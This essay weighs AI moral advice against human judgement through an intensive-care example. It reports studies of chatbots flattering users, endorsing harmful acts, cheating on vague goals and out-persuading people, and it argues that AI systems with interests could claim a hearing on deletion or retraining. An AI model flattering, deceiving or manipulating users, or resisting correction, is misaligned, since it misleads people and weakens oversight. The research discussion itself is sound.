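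We should be careful about what these ratings measure. One of Aharoni and colleagues' pairs was about a man who robs a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The student wrote that the man had robbed a hard-working person "just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the passer-by's "right to safety and personal autonomy". Both concluded that armed robbery is wrong, so people were choosing between explanations of the same verdict. GPT-4's explanation sounds more like an ethics textbook. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style.

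Even if differences in style were removed, 900 people calling a piece of advice "morally correct" would show only that they agree with it or find it convincing. Their agreement would be good evidence if they were reliable judges of hard moral questions, but reliable judges would have less need of the advice. We also can't treat Appiah's advice as correct by definition and count GPT-4o's departures from it as mistakes. He may be wrong, and his job includes telling readers things they would rather not hear.

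An AI's agreement with an expert wouldn't prove that its moral advice is correct. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It could learn from only one ethicist at a time, because it had no way to handle two who disagreed. Even a perfect version would therefore have predicted only what its trainer would advise, and a different trainer might have produced a different program.

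AI models can also appear to agree with the public's moral judgements more closely than they do. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how researchers there compared two ChatGPT models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings were correlated with the human ones but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good acts higher and bad acts lower than people did.

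### An adviser that takes your side

Suppose the doctor snaps at the patient's son when he asks for the third time about a treatment she has ruled out. That evening she describes the quarrel to her AI assistant and asks whether she was wrong. It might tell her that she was under great pressure and had set a reasonable boundary.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where voters had blamed the writer, yet the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest acts described to them, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. The study tested models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may flatter people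 more or less.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale than those who talked to the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. Effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where people presumably knew less about the situation and had only the reply to judge by.

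Cheng and colleagues also looked at what people wrote to the other person in the conflict. After critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after flattering ones. This may be because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

Participants rated the flattering replies as better advice and trusted the flattering chatbot more. In the live conversations, they also said they were more likely to use it again. Yet the flattering replies made them less willing to apologise, which is a further reason to doubt that popular moral advice is good. People's preference for flattery also gives companies a motive to keep it. Labelling replies as AI-written doesn't seem to help, since they had the same effect on people's judgements whether people believed a human or an AI had written them.

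It is harder to say how much of the difference flattery caused. Every reply either approved or disapproved of what the person had done, so the critical replies may have made people more contrite than they would have been without any advice. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies and found that people often read them as approval. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem if we trust the voters, who were internet users choosing to judge strangers' conflicts.

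Even so, an adviser that hears only the doctor's account and tends to approve of what she did will make it easier for her not to ask the son whether she treated him badly. She needs to know, partly because his view of his father's wishes might be important.

### Cheating without asking for it

People who ask for advice still have to act on it, but they may never have to face the moral question if they give a machine the task itself. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to do tasks in which cheating was profitable. Participants induced more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do.

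Suppose someone earns more money the higher a die lands, and a machine reports the rolls. If the person has to write precise rules, cheating requires something like "when the die shows two, report six", which is hard to write without noticing that it is an instruction to lie. But if the person only has to set a goal, they can tell the machine to put profit ahead of accuracy. The machine then reports sixes to meet that goal, and the person collects the money without having put the lie into words.

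Honest and dishonest methods can both meet a vague goal, so the person who sets it can hope the machine uses honest ones, benefit if it doesn't, and avoid finding out which it used. If someone complains, the person can say that they asked for good results and the machine chose how to get them, and this may even feel true to them.

The hospital manager who sets up the doctor's morning list could do the same thing without meaning to cheat anyone. He would never write a rule telling the software to show the gloomiest line about any patient who has occupied a bed for three weeks, but he might well set its goal as "shorter stays". If gloomy lines lead doctors to stop treatment earlier, the software could learn to show them. The manager would have chosen the goal and a doctor would have signed each decision, but nobody would have considered whether it was right to frighten doctors into freeing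 beds.

People usually give vague instructions for innocent reasons. The manager doesn't know how to shorten stays, so he wants the software's help, and patients generally like going home. A rule against broad goals would make delegation nearly useless. A more practical rule would require him to write down what the software must not do to reach the goal, and require someone to check the list the software produces. Writing the prohibitions would force him to think about wrongs that are not mentioned in the goal.

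### What people hand over in ordinary conversations

Experiments give participants moral advice, so they can't show how often people let a chatbot settle moral questions in everyday life. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for signs of this in real conversations. Its study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), covers conversations that might distort a user's value judgements, actions or beliefs about reality. It distinguishes potential distortion from "actualized" distortion, where the conversation contains evidence that the distortion happened.

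Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for distorted value judgements was rarer. Actualized distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and actualized distortion of actions in 0.018%. The researchers found no actualized distortion of value judgements.

That zero offers limited reassurance, because a shift in someone's standards is harder to detect from conversations than an action is. A user who sends a message that the AI wrote may come back and say so, but someone whose standards have shifted has less to report and may not know that it has happened. Most participants in the trolley experiment believed they would have judged the same way without ChatGPT's advice, so they would probably not have told the chatbot that it had changed their values.

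The rates are also low partly because about 40% of the conversations counted were about technical subjects such as software development, where people seldom ask for moral verdicts. The rates must be higher among conversations about relationships or family quarrels. Even at these low overall rates, the study estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

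Anthropic produced these data about its own product and has an interest in low numbers. Outsiders can't easily read the conversations to check how the company classified them. But only a developer has access to conversations on this scale, and publishing any such rates gives critics something to use. The results may not hold for other companies' chatbots, particularly ones designed as companions.

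Anthropic's study mostly concerns unplanned influence, while Hackenburg and colleagues studied deliberate persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. In written conversations, the canvassers moved people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points compared with a control group, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. AI also raised charitable giving by between 17 and 26 points over the control group, compared with 6.6 for the canvassers.

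The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage, since people who persuade for a living often rely on their voice and face. Persuading someone to give to charity is also not a bad thing. Hackenburg and colleagues say that concrete facts about what a donation achieves are effective, and people rated the AI higher than the canvassers on giving these. They also rated it higher on stirring their emotions and making them anticipate regret, and a company could use those methods for worse causes. The participants in the other experiments noticed very little, which gives a doctor reason to doubt that she can always tell when software is trying to persuade her.

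### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor was worried about the long-term effects of handing moral decisions to machines well before there were chatbots to ask. Her argument about moral deskilling, published in 2015, goes roughly as follows:

1. Judging well in moral matters is partly a skill. It includes noticing what matters in a situation and knowing how much weight to give it.
2. People acquire and keep this skill by practising it in situations where something is at stake.
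3. Machines that make moral decisions for people take away their chances to practise.
4. So people who rely on such machines will become worse at judging for themselves.

The argument is most persuasive about beginners. The doctor learned to deal with divided families by handling them clumsily as a trainee, seeing a relative's face fall, and doing a little better next time. A trainee whose assistant drafts every decision may never have to work out why an old remark about nursing homes should count. Such trainees will review the drafts themselves when they become senior doctors.

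The claim that moral judgement is partly a skill rests mainly on philosophical argument, though some people are clearly better than others at noticing when a relative is holding something back. The claim that moral judgement needs practice is plausible by analogy with other skills. But the evidence on those skills is mixed, as the conflicting colonoscopy studies show, and none of it concerns moral judgement.

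Researchers have tested part of the claim that machines take away practice in moral judgement. Studies by Landes and colleagues and by Krügel and colleagues found that people often accept a recommendation on a moral question without needing an argument for it. But AI can also create chances to practise. Someone who asks a chatbot about the laptop might otherwise have sold it online without thinking about the uncle, and an assistant that reads four hundred pages of notes leaves the doctor more time with the family. Vallor herself acknowledged that technology could improve moral skills as well as erode them.

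None of these experiments tested her conclusion. The one by Lyu and colleagues comes closest, because it measured people's unaided judgements two weeks after they had used the AI. It found that people's moral leanings had changed, but this doesn't show a loss of skill, because someone can come to care more about consequences without becoming a worse judge.

Researchers could properly test Vallor's conclusion even if they disagreed about the right verdict in a given case. They could follow two groups of trainee doctors for a year, one with AI drafts and one without, and then have each trainee meet a family, played by actors, to discuss whether a patient should stay on a ventilator. They could record which considerations the trainees noticed, whether they could explain the son's view in terms he would accept, and whether their verdicts changed when someone reworded the case without altering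 the facts. If the trainees who had used AI drafts did worse, the result would support Vallor's conclusion.

Such a test could also show whether AI can make people better at moral reasoning. Landes and colleagues note that some philosophers have proposed AI advisers that ask Socratic questions and leave the verdict to the user. The encouraging evidence is indirect. Landes and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. This suggests that dialogue can correct factual beliefs, on which many moral judgements depend. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people apologised more after critical replies than after flattering ones, and the critical replies were more likely to consider the other person's perspective.

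But neither experiment tested whether people later reasoned better about a new moral problem without the AI. The people who apologised may have thought harder about the other person, or they may have accepted the AI's verdict that they were at fault, just as others accepted its verdict that they weren't. A Socratic assistant might ask the doctor what the patient knew about nursing homes when he said he would hate to live in one. To test whether this improved her judgement, researchers would have to see if she asked the next patient's daughter the same question unprompted.

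## Should humans be the moral arbiters

Experiments can show that AI advice changes what people think is right, but who ought to decide is a moral question that experiments can't settle. There are at least five arguments that a human should decide. An arbiter may be the source of the standards, the judge of the particular case, the holder of a veto or the person who answers for the result. A good argument for giving a human one of these roles may not support giving them another.

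### Someone to answer for the decision

Suppose the hospital lets the assistant decide, the stroke patient dies, and a review later finds that he would probably have gone home. His daughter asks who is responsible. The argument from answerability is that there should always be someone to tell her:

1. Somebody should be able to answer for a decision that ends a life.
2. It is fair to make people answer only for what they controlled.
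3. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine decides.
4. So a human should make such decisions.

The claims about control come from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it and can freely choose among alternatives. In its account, the maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is therefore at fault, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

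Machines that learn while they work upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines lifts in an office tower that adapt to the traffic by trial and error. They leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lifts to do that, and the maker couldn't have predicted it because they had changed their own settings since installation. Some errors are unavoidable in a system that learns this way. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody had enough control to be responsible.

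Matthias thought society could no longer do without learning machines, so he did not conclude that humans should take these decisions back. Law and morality would have to find another way to deal with the gap. He dismissed the idea of having an expert verify each result, since a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in a remote area is used because no expert is available there.

A doctor in an intensive-care unit is an expert, but her signature may not close the responsibility gap. Matthias says that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do, and the AI assistant has read four hundred pages that the doctor hasn't. If she signs without being able to check its work, the patient's daughter can blame her for something she didn't control, which is the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

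The argument therefore supports having a human who answers for the result, but that person need not have judged the case. The hospital's director could test the assistant on past patients, accept its error rate and answer for that choice. Matthias thinks statistics help little here, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't rule out errors by the rest. Still, we can reasonably ask a director who knowingly accepted a 3% risk why she did. But she can't explain the reasoning that led to this man's death. If his daughter is owed that explanation as well as compensation, a person must have considered his case.

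### Being told and understanding

Now suppose that the assistant is reliable and the doctor does whatever it recommends. She will usually do the right thing, but many philosophers think something would still be missing. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) considers someone who wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat. It seems fine for them to ask a friend whether animals can suffer and believe the answer, but odd to ask whether eating meat is wrong and believe that answer without hearing any reasons. Hills calls a moral verdict without reasons "pure moral testimony".

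Her explanation, which goes back to *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding. To understand why it is right to stop the ventilator, the doctor must grasp the reason, perhaps that treatment could at best give the man a life he said he would hate. Hills breaks this grasp down into six abilities. The doctor must be able to follow someone else's explanation, put it in her own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and give the reason when told the conclusion. She must also be able to do the last two in similar cases, such as a patient who faces the same nursing home but never objected to it. People develop these abilities through practice.

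Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases, and partly because an action has moral worth only if someone does it for the reasons that make it right. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of self-interest does the right thing but earns no moral credit. Hills would say much the same of a well-meaning shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to.

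If people ought to act for the right reasons, and can't grasp those reasons from a bare verdict, they should make their own moral judgements. This supports having a human judge, but it doesn't rule out help from AI, because Hills doesn't object to advice that people critically assess. A draft that includes reasons is acceptable if the doctor weighs them, though the trolley experiments suggest that many people wouldn't.

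It is less clear that deferring is wrong. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) objects that the value of understanding shows only that relying on testimony is often less than ideal, not that anyone would do better to disregard a reliable source. Hills accepts that some people should defer. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's character Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it, and should take the word of women who are better at it. The doctor might be in Peter's position if she knew that she tended to undervalue life with a disability.

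A more serious difficulty is that the benefit and the risk fall on different people. If the assistant would be right more often than a doctor who insists on judging for herself, she gains the moral worth while her patient bears the greater risk of a wrong decision. The argument from understanding therefore works much better for decisions about one's own life.

The six abilities are also not obviously unique to humans. Judging by its output, a language model can follow an explanation, rephrase it and apply it to a similar case. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's account is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-person experience matters to moral understanding. If experience matters, people have an advantage over AI, but some people have more relevant experience than others. For example, a young doctor who has never been seriously ill has less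 experience of illness to draw on than many of her patients.

### The right to decide about one's own life

Some decisions belong to a person even if someone else would decide better. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) describes a teaching program about Dax Cowart, a real man who suffered severe, very painful burns in an accident. His doctors treated him against his will, and he insisted on his right to make them stop. Users of the program watch interviews with Cowart, his mother, his lawyer and his doctor, and are periodically asked whether to grant his request. A user could decide the treatment was good for Cowart and still think nobody had the right to force it on him.

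According to the argument from self-government, people who have to live under a decision should have power over it, and wisdom alone doesn't entitle anyone else to take that power away. On this view, a machine that knows better has no more right to decide for someone than a doctor would. This supports giving the affected person a veto and judging the decision by their values.

Respect for self-government makes the man on the ventilator the arbiter, with his wishes judged from the best evidence available. The doctor has authority only on his behalf. If he had written that the hospital should follow an AI's recommendation when he could no longer speak, respecting his self-government would mean following it even if the doctor disagreed.

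A community could vote to let software apply its rules, just as it lets judges apply its laws, and would still govern itself as long as it could change the rules or withdraw the software. Lara and Deckers worry about systems whose values nobody can challenge. Such a system, built in the nineteenth century, would have kept giving nineteenth-century advice about slavery and the role of women. They also worry that designers would build their own interests into it. Self-government in public matters therefore requires humans to set the standards and hold a veto over the system, but it doesn't require them to judge every case.

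### Moral judgement as a duty to oneself

Another argument is that we owe it to ourselves to keep making moral decisions. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) draws on Aristotle, Kant, John Stuart Mill and the philosopher Motsamai Molefe for the idea that people have a duty to develop their faculties, including reason and empathy. Its example is an email to a colleague who has hurt you. To write it, you have to imagine how your colleague will take it and decide whether to retaliate, make peace or demand justice. If a chatbot writes a polished email for you in seconds, you may not do either.

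Vallor argued that moral judgement needs practice. If so, people with a duty to develop it shouldn't hand their moral decisions to machines. This argument needn't depend on people making worse decisions, as her worry about moral deskilling does. Lara and Deckers cite van Wynsberghe and Robbins for an Aristotelian version, in which exercising moral understanding is part of a good life even if machines reason better.

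This argument supports having humans judge, but only often enough to develop and keep the ability. Similarly, a duty to develop a musical talent doesn't require playing at every concert. The doctor can practise her judgement on the email to her colleague, quarrels at home and the many cases in which she judges at least as well as the assistant. If the assistant would serve the stroke patient better, her need for practice doesn't justify overruling it.

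The Cape Town article also says that the duty is never purely individual. The state and the community must create the conditions for people to develop, and designers could make chatbots that prompt users to question and compare. On this reading, the duty concerns how we build AI and teach people more than who signs the ventilator decision.

### Having nothing to lose

Many people feel that the assistant shouldn't decide whether a man lives, because it has no father, will never need a ventilator and can't go to prison.

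But we usually want a judge to have no stake in the outcome. We would trust the son's opinion less if he stood to inherit his father's house, and a judge who owned shares in the hospital would have to step aside. The objection must be that something with no stake in anything can't understand what is at stake for others.

Lara and Deckers defend a version of the view that humans should be the moral arbiters with a story about Geoff, who grew up eating mussels. On an island he finds unknown animals that look like mussels and decides to cook them. If they said "cook me" just as he was about to drop them into boiling water, he might be so touched that he would change his mind. Lara and Deckers think a computer would go on treating the animals as mussels, because it relies on features that someone specified in advance. They know of no computer that is more sensitive to human moral interests than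 "a deckchair".

As a prediction, this has not held up well. A current language model told that the shellfish had spoken would very probably advise Geoff to put them down. Lara and Deckers could reply that the model only imitates sensitivity, and they may be right. But if the imitation reliably picked out the facts that matter, it is hard to say what the patient would lose. He might lose something in a case so unusual that the imitation failed, which is a reason for testing and for a human veto.

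The difference is clearer after the decision. As far as anyone knows, the assistant can't regret what it decided, and the daughter would have no reason to accept an apology from it. AI's lack of a stake is therefore best used to argue that a human should answer for the result.

### The case for a better judge

The case against humans as moral arbiters begins with how badly they judge. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) gives examples of people who fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment throws a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. Racist intuitions distort the judgements of people who believe in equality. Married people are more aggressive towards each other when their blood sugar is low. Outbreaks of plague in India and Zaire in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria,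 which have higher rates of illness and death, did not.

A judge without these faults already exists in philosophy. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that moral statements are about the reactions of an "ideal observer". Roughly, to say that an act is right is to say that this observer would approve of it. The observer

- knows all the non-moral facts,
- can imagine and use all of them at once,
- has no interests that favour anyone in particular,
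- is free from passion,
- is consistent, and
- is otherwise a normal person.

Critics objected that no human could fit this description. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that software could come closer than humans do. Their artificial moral advisor first learns the user's values, either by having her state them or by asking what she thinks is right in various situations. It then gathers the facts relevant to her values, works out how well each option satisfies those values, and recommends the best option. It could also rank the others.

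Firth's observer considers every fact and its verdicts apply to everyone, whereas the advisor needs the user's values to determine which facts matter. It therefore concludes only what users ought to do given their own principles. The human remains the source of the standards and is free to reject the advice, so the proposal conflicts with the arbiter claim only if "arbiter" means the judge of the particular case.

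The case for AI assistance is strongest where consistency matters most. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes using AI to correct for ignorance, confusion and bias in human moral judgement, with kidney transplant allocation as a test case. Two similar patients should have the same chance of a kidney whoever is on duty, but a tired committee might not treat them consistently.

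Today's chatbots fall short of the advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu imagined. Even if people rate their moral advice highly, it changes too much with the wording of a question to be consistent, and it favors the user too often to be disinterested. It is reasonable to compare real doctors with real software, or ideal doctors with ideal software, but not to compare a real doctor, who may be hungry, with Firth's ideal observer.

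The advisor also raises the problem of whose values it should use. If the doctor enters her own, it will help her apply them to a man who may not share them. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that people could share an advisor, which would then consider a vegetarian partner when booking a restaurant. In the hospital, the advisor would need to consider the patient's values, but his son and daughter disagree about what those are.

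Giubilini and Savulescu would have experts install "moral filters" to stop bad people using the advisor for bad ends. For example, a filter might block advice on killing. They admit that the advisor would then be no help in the rare cases where killing is justified, but say this leaves us no worse off than without it. In intensive care, however, people disagree about whether stopping a ventilator is killing a patient or letting him die, so whoever wrote the filter would have settled a large part of the doctor's question before the doctor asked it.

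### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers object instead that the advisor leaves its user too passive. Once she has entered her values, she only has to accept or reject the result. She doesn't need to understand how it follows from her values, and if the software fails, she may be no better at deciding than before.

Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to make people reconsider their values. Their advisor might tell a utilitarian, who believes in doing the most good for everyone, to give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third instead, and conclude that her principles were too demanding. But Lara and Deckers doubt that users would often question their values in this way. The experiments in which people accepted moral recommendations that came without reasons suggest that Lara and Deckers are right.

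Their alternative is a Socratic assistant, which questions the doctor's own verdict instead of deriving one from her values, as the advisor does. Suppose she says she will stop the ventilator because the man would hate the life ahead of him. The assistant might ask how she knows, and point out that the prognosis rests on an old scan. It could ask what she means by "independent", or why she continued treatment for a similar patient in March. It might tell her that most people would reject one of her assumptions, or that after nineteen hours on shift she is in no condition to make an important decision. She then defends her view or changes it. Once she has decided, the assistant helps her plan how to carry out the decision.

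This is a middle position because the doctor still makes the judgment, but not alone. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues on similar grounds that AI could be better than human teaching at improving people morally only if it increased their capacity to decide for themselves.

The Socratic assistant is less neutral than Lara and Deckers hope. They want it to have no ethical perspective built in, but it would press its users to be consistent. In the same article, they argue that "it is good to be consistent" is a judgement somebody has to make rather than something true by definition, and here the designers have made it. The choice of questions also steers people. An assistant that asks about the man's remark will lead the doctor in a different direction from one that asks who else needs the bed.

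Lara and Deckers also expect people to trust the assistant more than they trust other people. They suggest making it more appealing by giving it a personality like the user's, and conclude that users would then find it much harder to resist the force of reason. This suggestion looks unwise given the experiments with flattering chatbots. If people find the assistant hard to resist, they might have the final word but little freedom in deciding what it is. Still, the assistant's procedure is the most promising of these designs for training doctors and for decisions that can wait a day, though it would be less useful to a doctor with nine minutes before a family meeting.

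### What depends on the nature of moral truth

How far we should trust an AI's moral judgement depends partly on what moral judgements are about, which is a question in metaethics. Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong independently of what anyone thinks. If so, moral questions have factual answers, as questions in geography do, and an AI might be better than us at finding them.

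The philosopher Sarah McGrath discussed deference in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and raised a difficulty for realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). The difficulty runs roughly as follows:

1. If moral truths are independent of us, there is nothing wrong with deferring to someone who knows them better.
2. But there is something wrong with moral deference.
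3. So moral truths are not independent of us.

McGrath presents this as a formidable puzzle, not a refutation. *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* describes a related problem. Beliefs normally respond to testimony from a good source, so if moral judgements shouldn't respond to it, perhaps they aren't beliefs.

Realists can reply that deference is a good way to reach moral truth, and that its flaw is a moral one, such as the lack of understanding that concerns Hills. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead attributes our suspicion of moral deference to the fact that we would usually be deferring to someone no better placed than ourselves, which is suspicious on any subject. If that is right, we should become less suspicious as AI becomes clearly better than us at moral judgement. A realist who accepts this explanation should be willing, in principle, to trust an AI's moral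 judgement over her own.

We would find it difficult to know when that time had come, because moral questions have no answer key. We could train an AI only on the writings of a society that accepted slavery, and test whether it concluded that slavery was wrong. If it did, that would be impressive evidence that it could reason beyond its sources. But this kind of test works only when we are already confident of the answer, and the doctor wants help with questions she is unsure about.

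Suppose instead that moral truths rest on human attitudes, such as what people would approve of if they were calm and well informed. Humans are then the source of morality, and no AI could discover moral truths independent of us. But this doesn't establish that humans should be the arbiters, because the source of a standard isn't always the best judge of what follows from it. A club's lawyer, for example, may understand its rules better than the members who wrote them. Similarly, the doctor might value both honesty and kindness but be wrong about what they require of her when she talks to the son. The artificial moral advisor is meant to help with this kind of mistake.

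On an attitude-based view, people have a stronger claim to judge when existing attitudes don't settle the question. The patient probably never imagined spending three weeks on a ventilator after a stroke, so he may have had no wish about it, just as the assistant had no estimate until the doctor asked for one. In that case, neither an AI nor his daughter can predict his wish, and the people responsible for him have to decide.

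Metaethics doesn't settle who has the right to decide. Cowart could demand control over his treatment whether or not moral truths exist independently of us. Even if an AI's moral judgments were always correct, that would give him a reason to believe them, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to treat him against his will.

### Which humans, and what if they disagree

Making humans the moral arbiters gives the final say to people who disagree with each other. Lara and Deckers cite an MIT project that asked more than two million people, from over two hundred countries, what driverless cars should do in moral dilemmas. The answers varied significantly between cultural traditions.

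In practice, the human arbiters may be the employees of a software company or the experts it consults. Giubilini and Savulescu would allow for disagreement by offering different versions of the advisor, such as Catholic and utilitarian ones. Lara and Deckers argue that having several systems that make people's decisions for them would make disagreement worse. The same could happen with advisors. If the son consulted one and the daughter another, each might come to the family meeting with advice from a machine that supported what they already thought.

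The best reply is to give different people different roles instead of looking for one arbiter. The patient's values are the standard, and his daughter can report them but has no right to substitute her own. The doctor judges whether continued treatment fits those values, either child can demand a second opinion, and the hospital is accountable for the result. On public questions, such as who gets a kidney, citizens set the standard through their legislature. The company that makes the software should publish its moral filters and give outsiders a way to challenge them.

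This division suggests an order for dealing with disagreement, though it won't remove it. The doctor can begin with the questions that have answers, such as what the father said and when. If the son and daughter still disagree, they can go to a mediator or an ethics committee, and finally to a court. The court can decide what will happen, though its decision doesn't make either of them right. The loser has some reason to accept the decision because both sides were heard and can appeal.

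When in doubt, preferring the choice that can be reversed is a sensible rule for a short delay. The doctor can continue ventilation this week and stop it next week, but she can't stop it this week and resume it next week. The rule isn't neutral, though, because another month on a ventilator might be what the man would have refused.

### If the AI reasons better

If evidence someday shows that an AI judges cases like this one better than doctors do, including the moral part, whether a human should still have the final say depends on whose life it is. Cowart may reject even excellent reasoning about his own treatment, but his doctor has no similar right to be wrong about it, because her authority exists for his benefit. Her preference for making the decision herself is not a good enough reason to overrule an AI that better judges what he would want and what would be good for him.

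On this view, the doctor's role as judge is provisional, and she should give it up if something else reliably judges better for her patients. The patient's veto and the role of his values are not provisional in the same way, because neither was based on superior reasoning. Someone would also still need to answer to the daughter, even if the AI reasoned better. Whether doctors can use a veto well is a separate, practical question.

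The evidence would also have to cover the AI's values, because brilliant reasoning in mathematics or medicine doesn't show that an AI starts from acceptable ones, and an AI with bad values would pursue them more effectively if it reasoned well. If its moral reasoning is better than the doctor's, it should often be able to show her what she has missed, and she would then be agreeing with it rather than merely deferring.

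The hard case is when the AI has an excellent record but the human arbiter can't follow its reasons. On Hills's view, deferring to the AI may then be the best the arbiter can do, even if it is less than ideal. For a decision that ends a life, it would be reasonable to demand a much longer record and to let the family refuse.

### If AI systems have interests of their own

Lara and Deckers discuss Eric Dietrich, who thinks we should build robots morally better than us and then bring about our own extinction, leaving the world to them. He expects such robots to be conscious and capable of sympathy, and to realise that others matter just as they do. Lara and Deckers don't see how anything that people assembled out of molecules could have this sensitivity. They say little about why assembly by people should make the difference, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine can suffer.

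If some AI systems had interests, we would have to take them into account. That alone wouldn't entitle them to the final say, or even a vote. Newborn babies and dogs have interests, and we protect them without asking them to decide anything. But an AI could also understand a decision and argue about it, which would make it much more like the people whose self-government we protect by making humans the arbiters. If those who have to live under a decision should have power over it, that principle would apply to such an AI too. We also could no longer exclude it on the grounds that it has nothing at stake.

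The most defensible reply is that such systems would have a claim to be heard on decisions that affect them, such as whether to delete or retrain them, and that nobody, including the AI and the company that profits from it, should be the sole judge in their own case. This would make little difference in the intensive-care unit, because the assistant wouldn't bear the consequences of the decision about the ventilator. Its interests would give it no more say over this patient than the doctor's interests give her.

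## Whether human oversight works in practice

Giving a doctor the final say over an AI assistant's drafts protects her patients only if she can use it. If she has forty drafts to sign before noon, she is unlikely to review them closely enough to reject the bad ones, even if the hospital's rules let her reject any of them.

To use it, she needs:

- information, such as the date of the scan behind the one-in-twenty estimate;
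- time to read the parts of the record that matter;
- the competence to recognise a bad prognosis, or a draft that ignores what the patient wanted;
- the authority to reject the draft and have the ward act on her rejection;
- a reason to object when something looks wrong.

A reviewer needs skill, time and a reason to object, and having more of one rarely makes up for lacking another. An excellent specialist with twenty seconds per draft will miss the patient's old scan, and a trainee with all afternoon may miss it too. The reason to object is the easiest to overlook. If signing takes one click but rejecting a draft means writing a justification and getting a supervisor's approval, a tired doctor has a reason to sign. Some public agencies have similar requirements for officials who override an algorithm.

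### Rules that require a human

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize that officials may depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the term precisely.

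Green's first criticism is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. An organisation can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each one. Giving people discretion doesn't reliably help either, because they trust software too much in some cases and override it badly in others. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

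The second criticism is that a human overseer can make a flawed system look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless unless it can change sentences, and that if it can, the court's worries about error and bias return.

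*Loomis* is good evidence for this criticism, because the court made human discretion a condition of using the software. The survey as a whole is weaker evidence, since it shows what the policies require but not whether governments would have rejected the algorithms without those requirements. Green also accepts that officials may predict better with an algorithm's advice than alone, even if they oversee it badly.

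Green would move most of the scrutiny earlier. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval. In the hospital, this would mean testing whether doctors catch the assistant's mistaken prognoses before the hospital buys it. That seems clearly better than hoping they will, though the people who review the hospital's report would need time and competence too.

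### Why watching is harder than doing

Bainbridge (1983) described this difficulty before AI assistants existed, in *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers think the human operator is unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator mostly watches and gets little practice, but has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

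Even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over from an automated system also requires preparation. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing. A doctor who takes over a patient whose treatment an AI assistant has managed for three weeks would need similar preparation.

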